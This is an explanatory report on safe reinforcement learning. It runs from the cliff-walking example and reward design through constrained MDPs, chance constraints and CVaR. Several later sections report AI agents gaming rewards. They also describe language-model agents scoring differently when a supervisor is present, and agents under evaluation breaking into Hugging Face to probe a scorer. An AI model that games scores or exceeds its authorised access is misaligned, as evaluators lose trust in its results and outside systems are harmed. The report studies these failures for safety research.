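# Safe reinforcement learning: why the highest-reward policy may not be the safest

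## The cliff-walking example and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Engineers use it to control robots, play games such as Go and backgammon, and refine language models after their initial training on text.

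Safe reinforcement learning is the part of reinforcement learning that deals with harm. A program that maximises its average score can settle on behaviour with a small chance of a serious accident, because the gains when nothing goes wrong outweigh the rare loss. Researchers therefore usually measure harm separately from the score and set a limit on it. Their methods use the basic terms of ordinary reinforcement learning, nearly all of which can be illustrated with one small textbook puzzle.

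### The grid

The puzzle is Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice tasks, includes a ready-made version called *Cliff Walking*. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is the bottom-left square, the goal is the bottom-right square, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move earns −1. Stepping onto the cliff earns −100 and sends the player back to the start. One complete attempt, an *episode*, ends only when the player reaches the goal.

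The *agent* is the learner, here the player, and everything outside it is the *environment*. A *state* is the situation the agent is in. On this grid the state is the agent's square, which can be the start or any of the 36 squares in the upper three rows, making 37 states in all. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, here a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "go up once, then right as far as the last column, then down". The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode.

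The policy just described runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves (one up, eleven right, one down), so its return is −13. Each row further from the edge adds two moves, so the return is −15 along the next row up and −17 along the top row.

Many problems also use *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The textbook's cliff walk has no discounting (γ = 1), since the −1 per move already penalizes delay. The variant in *Beyond Expectations* (2024) gives 0 for an ordinary move, +1 for reaching the goal, and −1 for a fall, which ends the episode. In this variant, discounting is the only reason to reach the goal quickly.

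A *Markov decision process* (MDP) collects these pieces into one mathematical object: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a) and usually a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. How the agent came to its square makes no difference to what happens next. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's goal as the choice of a policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards from the starting state s₀:

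V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

E stands for the expectation, the average over all possible random outcomes, and T is the last step. A fall from the cliff enters the formula only as a reward of −100, weighted by the probability of falling.

An agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. The agent in the cliff walk explores using the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the best current estimate, and with probability ε it picks one of the four actions at random. The textbook sets ε = 0.1, so the agent picks at random on one move in ten, on average. A quarter of those picks are "down", so each move from an edge square has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall.

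### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning a policy. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. After every move, both shift one entry towards a target by a fraction α, the step size. Their updates differ only in the value they give to the next state.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
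| Update | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ] | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |
| Value of the next state s′ | that of the best action in s′, whether or not the agent takes it | that of the action a′ the agent actually takes in s′, random ones included |
| Path learned with ε = 0.1 | along the edge | further from the cliff, through the upper part of the grid |

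Here r is the reward for the move and s′ is the state it leads to. Sarsa is named after the five quantities in its update: state, action, reward, state, action.

This example shows how one term changes the route. Suppose an agent on the edge, seven moves from the goal, steps right, and the table already holds the correct values for an agent that makes no random moves. The goal is six moves from the new square, so "right" has the value −6. "Up" and "left" are each worth −8, and "down" is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the 13 moves from the start. Q-learning uses the best of the four values, so its target is −1 − 6 = −7, or −1 for each of the seven moves. Sarsa's target depends on what the agent does next. It is usually also −7, but one time in forty the agent steps down at random and the target is −114. Averaged over the four actions, weighted by their probabilities, Sarsa's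 target is about −9.8.

That reduction occurs at each square along the cliff, and repeated updates carry it back towards the start until the longer path has the higher value in Sarsa's table. The reduction never appears in Q-learning's table, however often the agent falls, because a fall lowers the entry for "down", which does not affect the maximum.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the split by the policy each algorithm evaluates. Q-learning is called *off-policy* because it evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the best-rated action. Sarsa is called *on-policy* because it evaluates the exploratory policy the agent actually follows. The split does not depend on the textbook's choice of ε. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), agents trained with ε = 0.3 split the same way, with Q-learning right above the cliff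 and Sarsa farther away.

### Sarsa's detour is a matter of reward

Sarsa takes the longer path, often called the "safe" or "safer" path, because that path earns more reward, not because Sarsa is the more cautious algorithm.

At ε = 0.1, the agent picks a tenth of its moves at random. On the edge path it makes at least eleven moves from squares that touch the cliff, ten along the edge and one from the start square, whose right-hand neighbour is cliff. Each of these moves has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. The chance of surviving all eleven is about 0.975¹¹, or 76%, so nearly one attempt in four ends in a fall. Falls reduce the agent's reward by more than 30 points per completed episode on average, while the detour along the top row takes only four extra moves. The longer path therefore earns this agent more reward, and Sarsa collects more reward per episode than Q-learning while both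 are learning.

Q-learning's values are correct for an agent that has stopped exploring, which is often the agent people care about. As *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes, researchers frequently train a Q-learning agent with random moves and then evaluate it at ε = 0, or they lower ε to 0 during training. On the standard grid, only the agent's own random moves can push it over the edge. Once those stop, the path along the edge has no risk of a fall, so the detour is longer without being any safer.

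Sarsa with a table of values also converges to an optimal policy if ε shrinks gradually. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) credits the proof to Singh and colleagues (2000). The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever while its policy becomes greedy in the limit. On the cliff grid, Sarsa switches to the edge late. By a rough calculation, ε has to drop a little below 0.01 before the expected loss from falls is smaller than the two points lost by taking the middle lane.

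The theory is less settled when ε stays fixed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Sarsa then converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* proves convergence only to a region of values, under conditions that some problems don't meet. It also describes the behaviour of table-based Sarsa as unknown when the policy depends only on the current state. Experiments reliably produce the longer path at ε = 0.1, but the proof behind it is weaker than textbook summaries suggest.

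So the original example is about accidents during learning, a real problem with its own methods, known as safe exploration. It shows little about the risk of a finished policy. Neither algorithm represents risk separately from reward. In both tables, a fall counts as a loss of 100 points, the same as 100 extra moves. If the grid's designer had set the penalty at −5, both algorithms would have treated a fall as no worse than five extra moves.

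Policies with nearly the same expected return can also differ in risk. *Beyond Expectations* tuned the chance of a random move and the discount factor until the short, risky route and the detour had similar expected returns. It then trained one policy with REINFORCE, a standard method that maximises expected return, and another with its own risk-averse method. The two policies had expected returns of 0.484 and 0.479, but the REINFORCE policy was more likely to fall.

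The random moves in that experiment come from the environment, so they continue after training ends. Gymnasium offers a slippery version of its grid in which the player sometimes slides at right angles to the intended direction. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses a harsher grid, where every sideways move on the edge has a 20% chance of ending in the cliff, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the game. The grid is designed so that a *risk-neutral* agent, which considers only the average total reward, takes the middle lane, while a risk-averse agent takes a longer route. All three risk-averse algorithms in the comparison found the longer route. On a grid like this, the route with the best average differs from the cautious route however long the agent trains.

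### Reward-optimal and negligible-risk policies

The rest of this report distinguishes between reward-optimal and negligible-risk policies. A *reward-optimal* policy has the highest expected return, regardless of any risk of harm that the reward doesn't account for. A *negligible-risk* policy keeps the probability of a stated harm below a limit that people set in advance. Papers usually call such a policy "safe" or "feasible", but those words make it easy to forget that somebody had to choose the harm and the limit.

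On the standard grid without random moves, the edge path is both reward-optimal and safe, with zero probability of a fall. A little permanent noise can make the reward-optimal policy differ from the safest one. If four moves in a thousand always go in a random direction, as they might on a robot with a worn wheel, each edge square has a 0.1% chance of a fall, and the ten of them together about 1%. Falls then lower the edge path's expected reward by about one point per trip, which is less than the two points lost by taking the middle lane. The edge path is therefore still reward-optimal, even though it sends the robot over the cliff about once in every hundred trips. The middle lane reduces that to about once in a thousand, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the first move, because the start square touches the cliff on either route.

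Is the middle lane a negligible-risk policy? The question has no answer until someone states three things.

- The harm. It might be any fall at all, or only a fall that breaks the robot. The probabilities will differ.
- The limit. If people accept a 2% chance of a fall per trip, even the edge path qualifies. At 0.5% only the longer routes do. At 0.05% no route on this grid qualifies, because the first move alone carries twice that risk.
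- The expected amount of use. A chance of one in a thousand may be acceptable for a single demonstration. Over 10,000 trips it means about ten falls.

The number of trips matters because the chance of at least one fall grows with each trip. If each trip independently carries a probability p of a fall, the probability of at least one fall in N trips is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep that below 1% over 1,000 trips, p has to be below about one in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the middle lane's fall probability.

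Whether any policy can meet such a limit depends on the kind of noise as well as the route. In Gymnasium's slippery version, the player slides only at right angles to the intended move. A player who chooses "left" on the start square and "up" on every square directly above the cliff therefore cannot fall, because no slide goes right from the start or down from the squares above the cliff. This policy takes extra moves to reach the goal through the upper rows, but it stays within any limit on falls, however many trips the player makes.

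## Why maximising reward can select a dangerous policy

On the cliff grid with permanent noise, the edge path had the highest average reward, even though the robot fell off the cliff about once in every hundred trips. The algorithms made no mistake, because expected return averages rare falls with frequent gains, and the gains outweighed the falls. Maximising reward can also select a dangerous policy when the reward omits a harm or misstates its size, when training includes too few accidents to show how likely they are, or when discounting reduces the weight of later harms.

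### Averaging a rare crash with frequent gains

A hypothetical delivery robot earns 100 points for arriving, loses 1 point for each step and loses C points if it crashes. To keep the arithmetic simple, it loses points for every step of its full route even if it crashes. It can choose between two routes.

| Route | Steps | Crash risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1% | 0.99 × 100 − 10 − 0.01C = 89 − 0.01C |
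| Long | 20 | 0.01% | 0.9999 × 100 − 20 − 0.0001C = 79.99 − 0.0001C |

The short route has the higher expected return until C reaches about 910. At C = 500, a reward-maximising robot takes the short route and gains about 4 points more per trip than it would on the long route. Over 10,000 trips it crashes about 100 times, compared with about once on the long route.

Whether the robot should skip the detour depends on how much harm a crash does. The detour adds 10 steps and lowers the crash probability by 0.0099, which works out to about 1,010 extra steps for each crash prevented. If a crash dents a parcel, the robot may be right to skip the detour. If a crash injures a pedestrian, few people would accept skipping it, but a robot with C = 500 skips it anyway.

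Raising C looks like the obvious repair, and on this map any value above 910 works. Suppose, though, that the long route on another map has 30 steps. Its expected return is then 69.99 − 0.0001C, and the break-even penalty rises to about 1,920. A penalty of 1,000 produces the safe choice on one map and the dangerous choice on the other:

| Length of the long route | Short route's return | Long route's return | Robot takes |
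|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 79.00 | 79.89 | the long route |
| 30 steps | 79.00 | 69.89 | the short route |

The two maps differ only in the length of the detour, so a crash is equally bad and equally likely on both. A direct limit on crash risk, say 0.1% per trip, would select the long route in both cases.

The break-even penalty follows a simple formula:

C = (extra steps ÷ reduction in crash probability) − 100

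The 100 is the arrival bonus that a crash forfeits. Dividing by the crash risk means that rarer crashes need larger penalties. If the short route's crash risk were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the 20-step detour would have the higher expected reward only with a penalty above about 11,000.

Designers seldom work backwards from an acceptable risk in this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of the reward functions closely. In all eight publications for which the design process was explained, the designers had used trial and error. They set some weights, trained a policy, looked at how it drove and adjusted the weights. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the setting in which it was tested. A designer who tuned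 C on the 20-step map could stop at 1,000 and ship a robot that takes the dangerous route on the 30-step map.

The same study includes a test that anyone can apply to a reward function before training. It uses the scores for a vehicle that stays parked, arrives or crashes halfway to find the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. For the delivery robot with C = 1,000, staying parked scores 0, a successful short trip 90 and a crash −1,010, so the break-even risk is 90 ÷ 1,100, or about 8%. A robot that crashes on one trip in thirteen therefore has a higher expected score than one that makes no deliveries.

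Of the nine driving rewards, out of ten, that allowed the calculation, seven gave a certain crash halfway to the destination a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine favoured driving over parking at a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, but the gap is far too wide for its imprecision to explain. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

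Designers have a practical reason to set lenient penalties. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is high enough, it learns never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves, so that the final policy is subject to the true penalty for a crash.

### Harms the reward omits or misstates

The delivery robot's reward at least has a term for crashes. If it has none for frightening pedestrians, frightening fifty of them doesn't lower a route's score, and the robot will choose that route if it is faster.

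A reward can also misstate a harm by scoring a habit that usually goes with good behaviour. Knox and colleagues found this practice, known as *reward shaping*, in at least 13 of the 19 driving publications. One reward penalised lane changes, which usually encourages steady driving but also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian near the kerb is behaving erratically.

*Reward hacking* is the usual term for an agent optimising a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and doing badly on the true goal as a result. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

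In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the second. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. Omitting rooms from the reward is harmless here as long as the omitted rooms combined matter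 no more to the owner than any single room included.

That condition is hard to meet in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose any policy, including policies that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If each policy is plotted as a point with those frequencies as coordinates, the contour lines joining policies of equal return are straight. Unless the proxy's contours are parallel to the true reward's, some change in policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

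The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not how much harm it does or whether training will ever take it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition clearly too restrictive. It also points out that a reward could be the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising this reversed reward would make things worse, but hardly anyone would call that hacking, because the reversed reward was never a plausible proxy.

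The blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses the same map to explain why a proxy often works well at first. The available policies fill a region with flat sides. Training that starts in the middle and climbs the proxy also raises the true return, provided the uphill directions for the two are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow it, which may lower the true return. A proxy that fails later can therefore look good early in training. This picture may not fit large neural networks well, since their training doesn't follow the steepest path on any such map, but late collapse does occur in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

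This failure is often harder to spot in large models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance rarely collapses altogether, and a model instead learns to look good under evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a separate hidden safety score. In one puzzle, a short path crosses a hazardous square, and the visible reward includes the penalty for crossing only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score.

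It is hard to call that cheating, because the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, and the prompts didn't describe the goal or the hazard. Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are more informative. Smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained directly on the visible reward and improved on it, but their hidden scores stayed flat or fell. The models could already find a rewarding path quickly, so they converged on it before trying the safe one.

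Most recorded reward hacking has done little damage, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. But they prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy performs catastrophically badly, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and passed tests. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get a change accepted, and therefore unlikely to cause a blackout. The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. Real agents fall short of that, and the proof doesn't establish how far short an agent must fall to avoid catastrophe.

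In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The incident illustrates agents pursuing a score by unauthorised means, but it does not test any safe-learning method.

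The scoring may have contributed. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report relaying a Fortune article, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, the lead author of the driving study, and two coauthors. An agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. This corresponds to C being zero in the delivery robot example, so trying to cheat could raise the expected score but never lower it. Knox considers this one probable reason for the behaviour.

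Current models differ widely in how often they exploit a scorer. The security company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With so few scenarios, a low rate is weak evidence of how a model would behave in other situations.

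### Learned rewards with a low average error

Engineers often can't write down a reward for what they want, so they train a model to predict it from examples, such as people's choices between two outcomes. Measuring the model's average error on examples it wasn't trained on is a natural check, but a low average can overstate how reliable the model is.

*Regret* is the difference between the true return of the best policy and that of the policy the agent ends up with. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper, uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has low error on its data but still produces a policy with large regret. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed level of expected error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

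A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the delivery robot's best route has a true return of 80. A shortcut over a railway crossing has a true return of −100, but the learned reward model rates it at +100. The crossing makes up one in a thousand of the examples, and the model is exact on all the others, so its average error is only 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 points. But when the robot maximises the learned reward, it takes the crossing on every trip and has a regret of 180.

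The model can rank the crossing above the best route only if it is wrong by more than 180 points at the crossing. If the crossing makes up one example in a thousand, an average error below 0.18 rules that out. If it makes up one in ten thousand, the average has to be below 0.018. A low enough average error therefore always rules out this mistake, but how low it must be depends on how well the examples cover the situations where a mistake would matter. A tester who knows only the average error can't tell whether it is low enough.

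The problem arises because training changes behaviour. The examples came from robots that almost never used the crossing, but the new policy uses it all the time. Engineers often try to limit this shift with *regularisation*, which penalises policies that stray far from a starting policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar problems persist even with regularisation. A learned measure of harm can fail in the same way as a learned reward.

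The mismatch is small if the model is accurate everywhere. In a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth points out that if a learned score is always within ε of the true one, the option that maximises it has a true score at most 2ε below the best available. This is because the learned score can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. He argues that real failures come from proxies that stop being even roughly right in some situations, as when people bred snakes to collect a reward for dead ones.

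An agent can also have large regret without causing harm. A robot that stays parked has a regret of 80 and hurts nobody. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), therefore compare an agent's result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. An agent that falls below this baseline has done damage. To judge how much, they add a second, usually far lower reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The closer the agent's result comes to that point, the more it has undone of what made the starting situation good. Comparison with the baseline shows that the parked robot is useless and the robot on the railway crossing is harmful, which their regrets of 80 and 180 would not show on their own.

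### Accidents too rare to appear in training

So far the delivery robot has known its crash risks. A robot that learns by trial and error must estimate them from its own trips, and 100 trips on each route are too few to do this reliably.

With a crash risk of 1% per trip, the robot would crash once on average in 100 trips on the short route, but the chance of no crashes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The table shows what the robot would conclude from a plain average of its results with C = 1,000.

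| Crashes in 100 trips on the short route | Probability | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 90 |
| 1 | 37% | 79 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 68 or less |

The long route has a crash risk of 0.01% per trip, so the chance of no crash in 100 trips is 99%. If there is no crash, the estimated return is 80. So in more than a third of training runs, the short route appears to be 10 points better, although on this map the long route is better by 0.89. Raising the penalty C does not change the estimates in those runs, because the robot multiplies C by an estimated crash risk of zero.

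The robot can also overestimate the risk. In about one run in a hundred, it crashes at least once on the long route. A single crash makes the estimated risk 1%, a hundred times the true figure, and the robot may avoid its safest option from then on. It needs about 300 trips on the short route, and about 30,000 on the long one, to have a 95% chance of crashing at least once.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) illustrates the same problem with the example of a speeding car. Higher speed earns more reward on nearly every drive, but in rare cases it leads to disaster on a slippery road. As disasters become rarer, the sampled returns cluster around the ordinary result, and the agent needs many more samples before its value estimates reflect the worst returns.

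Recording crashes as a separate cost doesn't remove the difficulty. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) observes that the constrained methods of its time suited costs that occur often, where the aim is to keep the average cost below a threshold. If the harm never appears in the data, a cost estimate can't reflect it any more than a reward estimate can.

One response is to extrapolate. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the losses above a high threshold and extends it to losses larger than any in the sample. In their numerical experiments, which include hedging a financial option, the method did better than common methods that rely on the observed losses alone. It suits finance because moderately large losses occur often enough to help estimate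 the very large ones. The delivery robot's record may not help in this way, because each trip either ends in a crash or goes perfectly well. Near misses could be used instead, if the robot recorded them and they predicted crashes.

### Harms that arrive late

The discount factor γ shrinks late penalties as well as late rewards. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and the penalty for a crash 500 steps away keeps 0.66%.

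Suppose the delivery robot can save ten steps now by overheating its motor, which is certain to cause a crash 500 steps later. With C = 1,000, the discounted crash penalty is about 6.6 points at the moment of choice, while the ten saved steps are worth about 9.6, so the robot overheats the motor. This choice does not result from a lack of data or a missing term in the reward, because the robot correctly predicts the crash and the penalty is a hundred times the saving before discounting.

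*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty has to be to prevent such choices. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. Let H be the longest possible delay between the action that makes harm unavoidable and the harm itself, and let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. Safe actions always have the higher value if

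C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For ordinary rewards between −1 and 0, the condition reduces to C > 1/γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, the required penalty per step grows quickly with the delay:

| Delay before the harm (steps) | Penalty per step must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 152 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

The result assumes that each action has a predictable outcome, so it covers the overheated motor but not the 1% chance of a crash on the short route. It also requires the designer to know the longest delay in advance, but the designer of a robot whose parts wear out over months may have to guess.

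A discount factor closer to 1 helps. With γ = 0.999, the crash 500 steps away counts for about 606 points, and overheating the motor is no longer worthwhile. But designers often choose a lower value because it makes learning easier. Knox and colleagues note that nearly all the driving papers they studied discounted future rewards for this reason, although a task with a definite end, such as a drive, normally calls for no discounting. A designer may therefore choose a crash penalty with the whole trip in mind, then train the policy with a discount factor that makes the end of the trip barely count.

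## Ways to define risk separately from reward

The delivery robot's penalty C had to represent both how bad a crash is and how many saved steps would make up for one. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually separate the two by recording harm in its own signal, the *cost*, and having people decide how much of it to allow.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d to an ordinary MDP. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost over an episode. The problem is then to

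maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy that meets every limit is called *feasible*. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and proposed constraints as the field's standard way to state safety requirements. They point out that safety engineers already work this way, by listing hazards that a system must avoid.

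Suppose a crash now has a cost of 1 and no penalty in the reward, though the robot still doesn't get the 100-point bonus for arriving.

| Route | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 89 | 0.01 |
| Long | 79.99 | 0.0001 |

Setting d = 0.001 gives the 0.1% limit on crash risk mentioned earlier. Only the long route meets this limit, so the robot takes it and gives up about 9 points per trip.

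An expected-cost limit can also make it optimal to choose some actions at random. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with the result that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time but may need this randomness. With d = 0.005, the delivery robot's best policy is to take the short route on a random 49% of trips, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.005 and the expected return to about 84. Each trip on the short route still has a 1% crash risk, so pedestrians there are no safer on the days the robot takes it.

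### What an average cost leaves out

If each crash has a cost of 1 and a trip has at most one crash, the expected cost equals the crash probability, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. The two differ when costs vary in size or build up over many steps.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which the mean cost per episode must not exceed 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100, four times the limit, in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) also points out that many harmless runs can offset a rare disaster when the limit applies to the mean.

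Tetteh and Fleming looked for this pattern in policies from five standard algorithms. They used three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the violation would have been visible from the mean alone. Only the policies from Constrained Policy Optimization met the limit on average, with a mean cost of 19, but their cost averaged 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. They also performed poorly, with a return of 2.9 on a task where three other algorithms reached about 25. The multiples are rough because each figure comes from only one to four training runs.

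*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) makes the related criticism that summed cost treats infrequent severe events like frequent mild ones. Consider two hypothetical versions of the delivery robot. One scratches a parked car on 10% of its trips, at a cost of 1. The other never scratches anything but injures somebody on 0.1% of its trips, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, so any limit on expected cost either allows both or rules out both.

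Part of the problem is that setting the number at 100 makes an injury count the same as a hundred scratches. A designer who thinks injuries are worse than that can raise the number, or use a CMDP to give injuries their own cost and limit. This fix only works for harms the designer has thought to list separately.

Eckel and colleagues argue that long violations do more harm than brief ones. In their example, an agent has to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone, where each step costs 1. Two paths have similar total costs, but one spends eight steps in a row inside the zone and the other never more than three. They propose a measure of duration for use during training. For each path, it divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the path's length. It then takes the largest result in each batch of paths and averages these over batches. The measure suits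 harms that grow with time, such as overheating. It is a poor guide to collisions, since a robot can hit a pedestrian in a single step and score only 1/50 on a 50-step path.

### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad outcome. If Z is the total cost of an episode, z a threshold and δ the largest acceptable probability, the constraint is

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ δ

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recommend this kind of limit where failure is well defined, as when a robot either hits an obstacle or doesn't. They don't discount costs in their chance constraint, because in many engineering problems a later threat matters as much as a present one. This avoids the error of the robot that overheated its motor.

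The weakness of this measure is that it ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold. If z = 1, the robot that scratches cars has a 10% chance of a bad outcome and the robot that injures people has a 0.1% chance, so a limit of 1% rules out the first robot and allows the second. Raising the threshold to 50 and lowering the limit to 0.05% allows the robot that scratches cars and rules out the one that injures people, but an injury with a cost of 100 still counts the same as a disaster with a cost of 10,000.

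Another version limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode:

P(s₀ or s₁ or … or s_H is unsafe) ≤ δ

where H is the last step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this *joint* chance constraint as hard to solve directly. An expected total cost is a sum with one term per step, which suits the usual learning algorithms. The probability of at least one unsafe state isn't such a sum, because a second visit adds nothing once the first has happened.

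### Limits on the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the size of large losses into account. Sort the episodes by cost, keep the worst fraction α and average their costs. As a formula, the limit is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du ≤ d, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed.

One way to measure the delivery robot's risk is the average cost of its worst 1% of trips. On the short route, 1% of trips end in a crash, so the worst 1% are all crashes and their average cost is 1. On the long route, only one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. The worst 1% of 10,000 trips is 100 trips, one of which is a crash, so their average cost is 0.01.

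Many papers define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least as high as the cut-off for the worst fraction, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) sets this equal to the integral. The two agree for continuous costs but can differ for yes-or-no harms. On the long route, the cut-off for the worst 1% is zero. Every trip has a cost of at least zero, so the conditional version averages over all trips and gives 0.0001, a hundred times too low. Some papers use α for the worst fraction (0.01), while Chow and colleagues use it for the confidence level (0.99).

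When the only possible costs are 0 and 1, CVaR contains no information beyond the crash probability p. It equals p/α up to a maximum of 1. A robot that crashes on half its trips and a robot on the short route both reach that maximum, so they have the same average cost in their worst 1% of trips. CVaR becomes useful when harms differ in size, as they do for the two robots that scratch cars and injure people.

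| Measure | Robot that scratches cars | Robot that injures people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Probability of a cost of 50 or more | 0 | 0.1% |
| Average cost in the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Highest possible cost | 1 | 100 |

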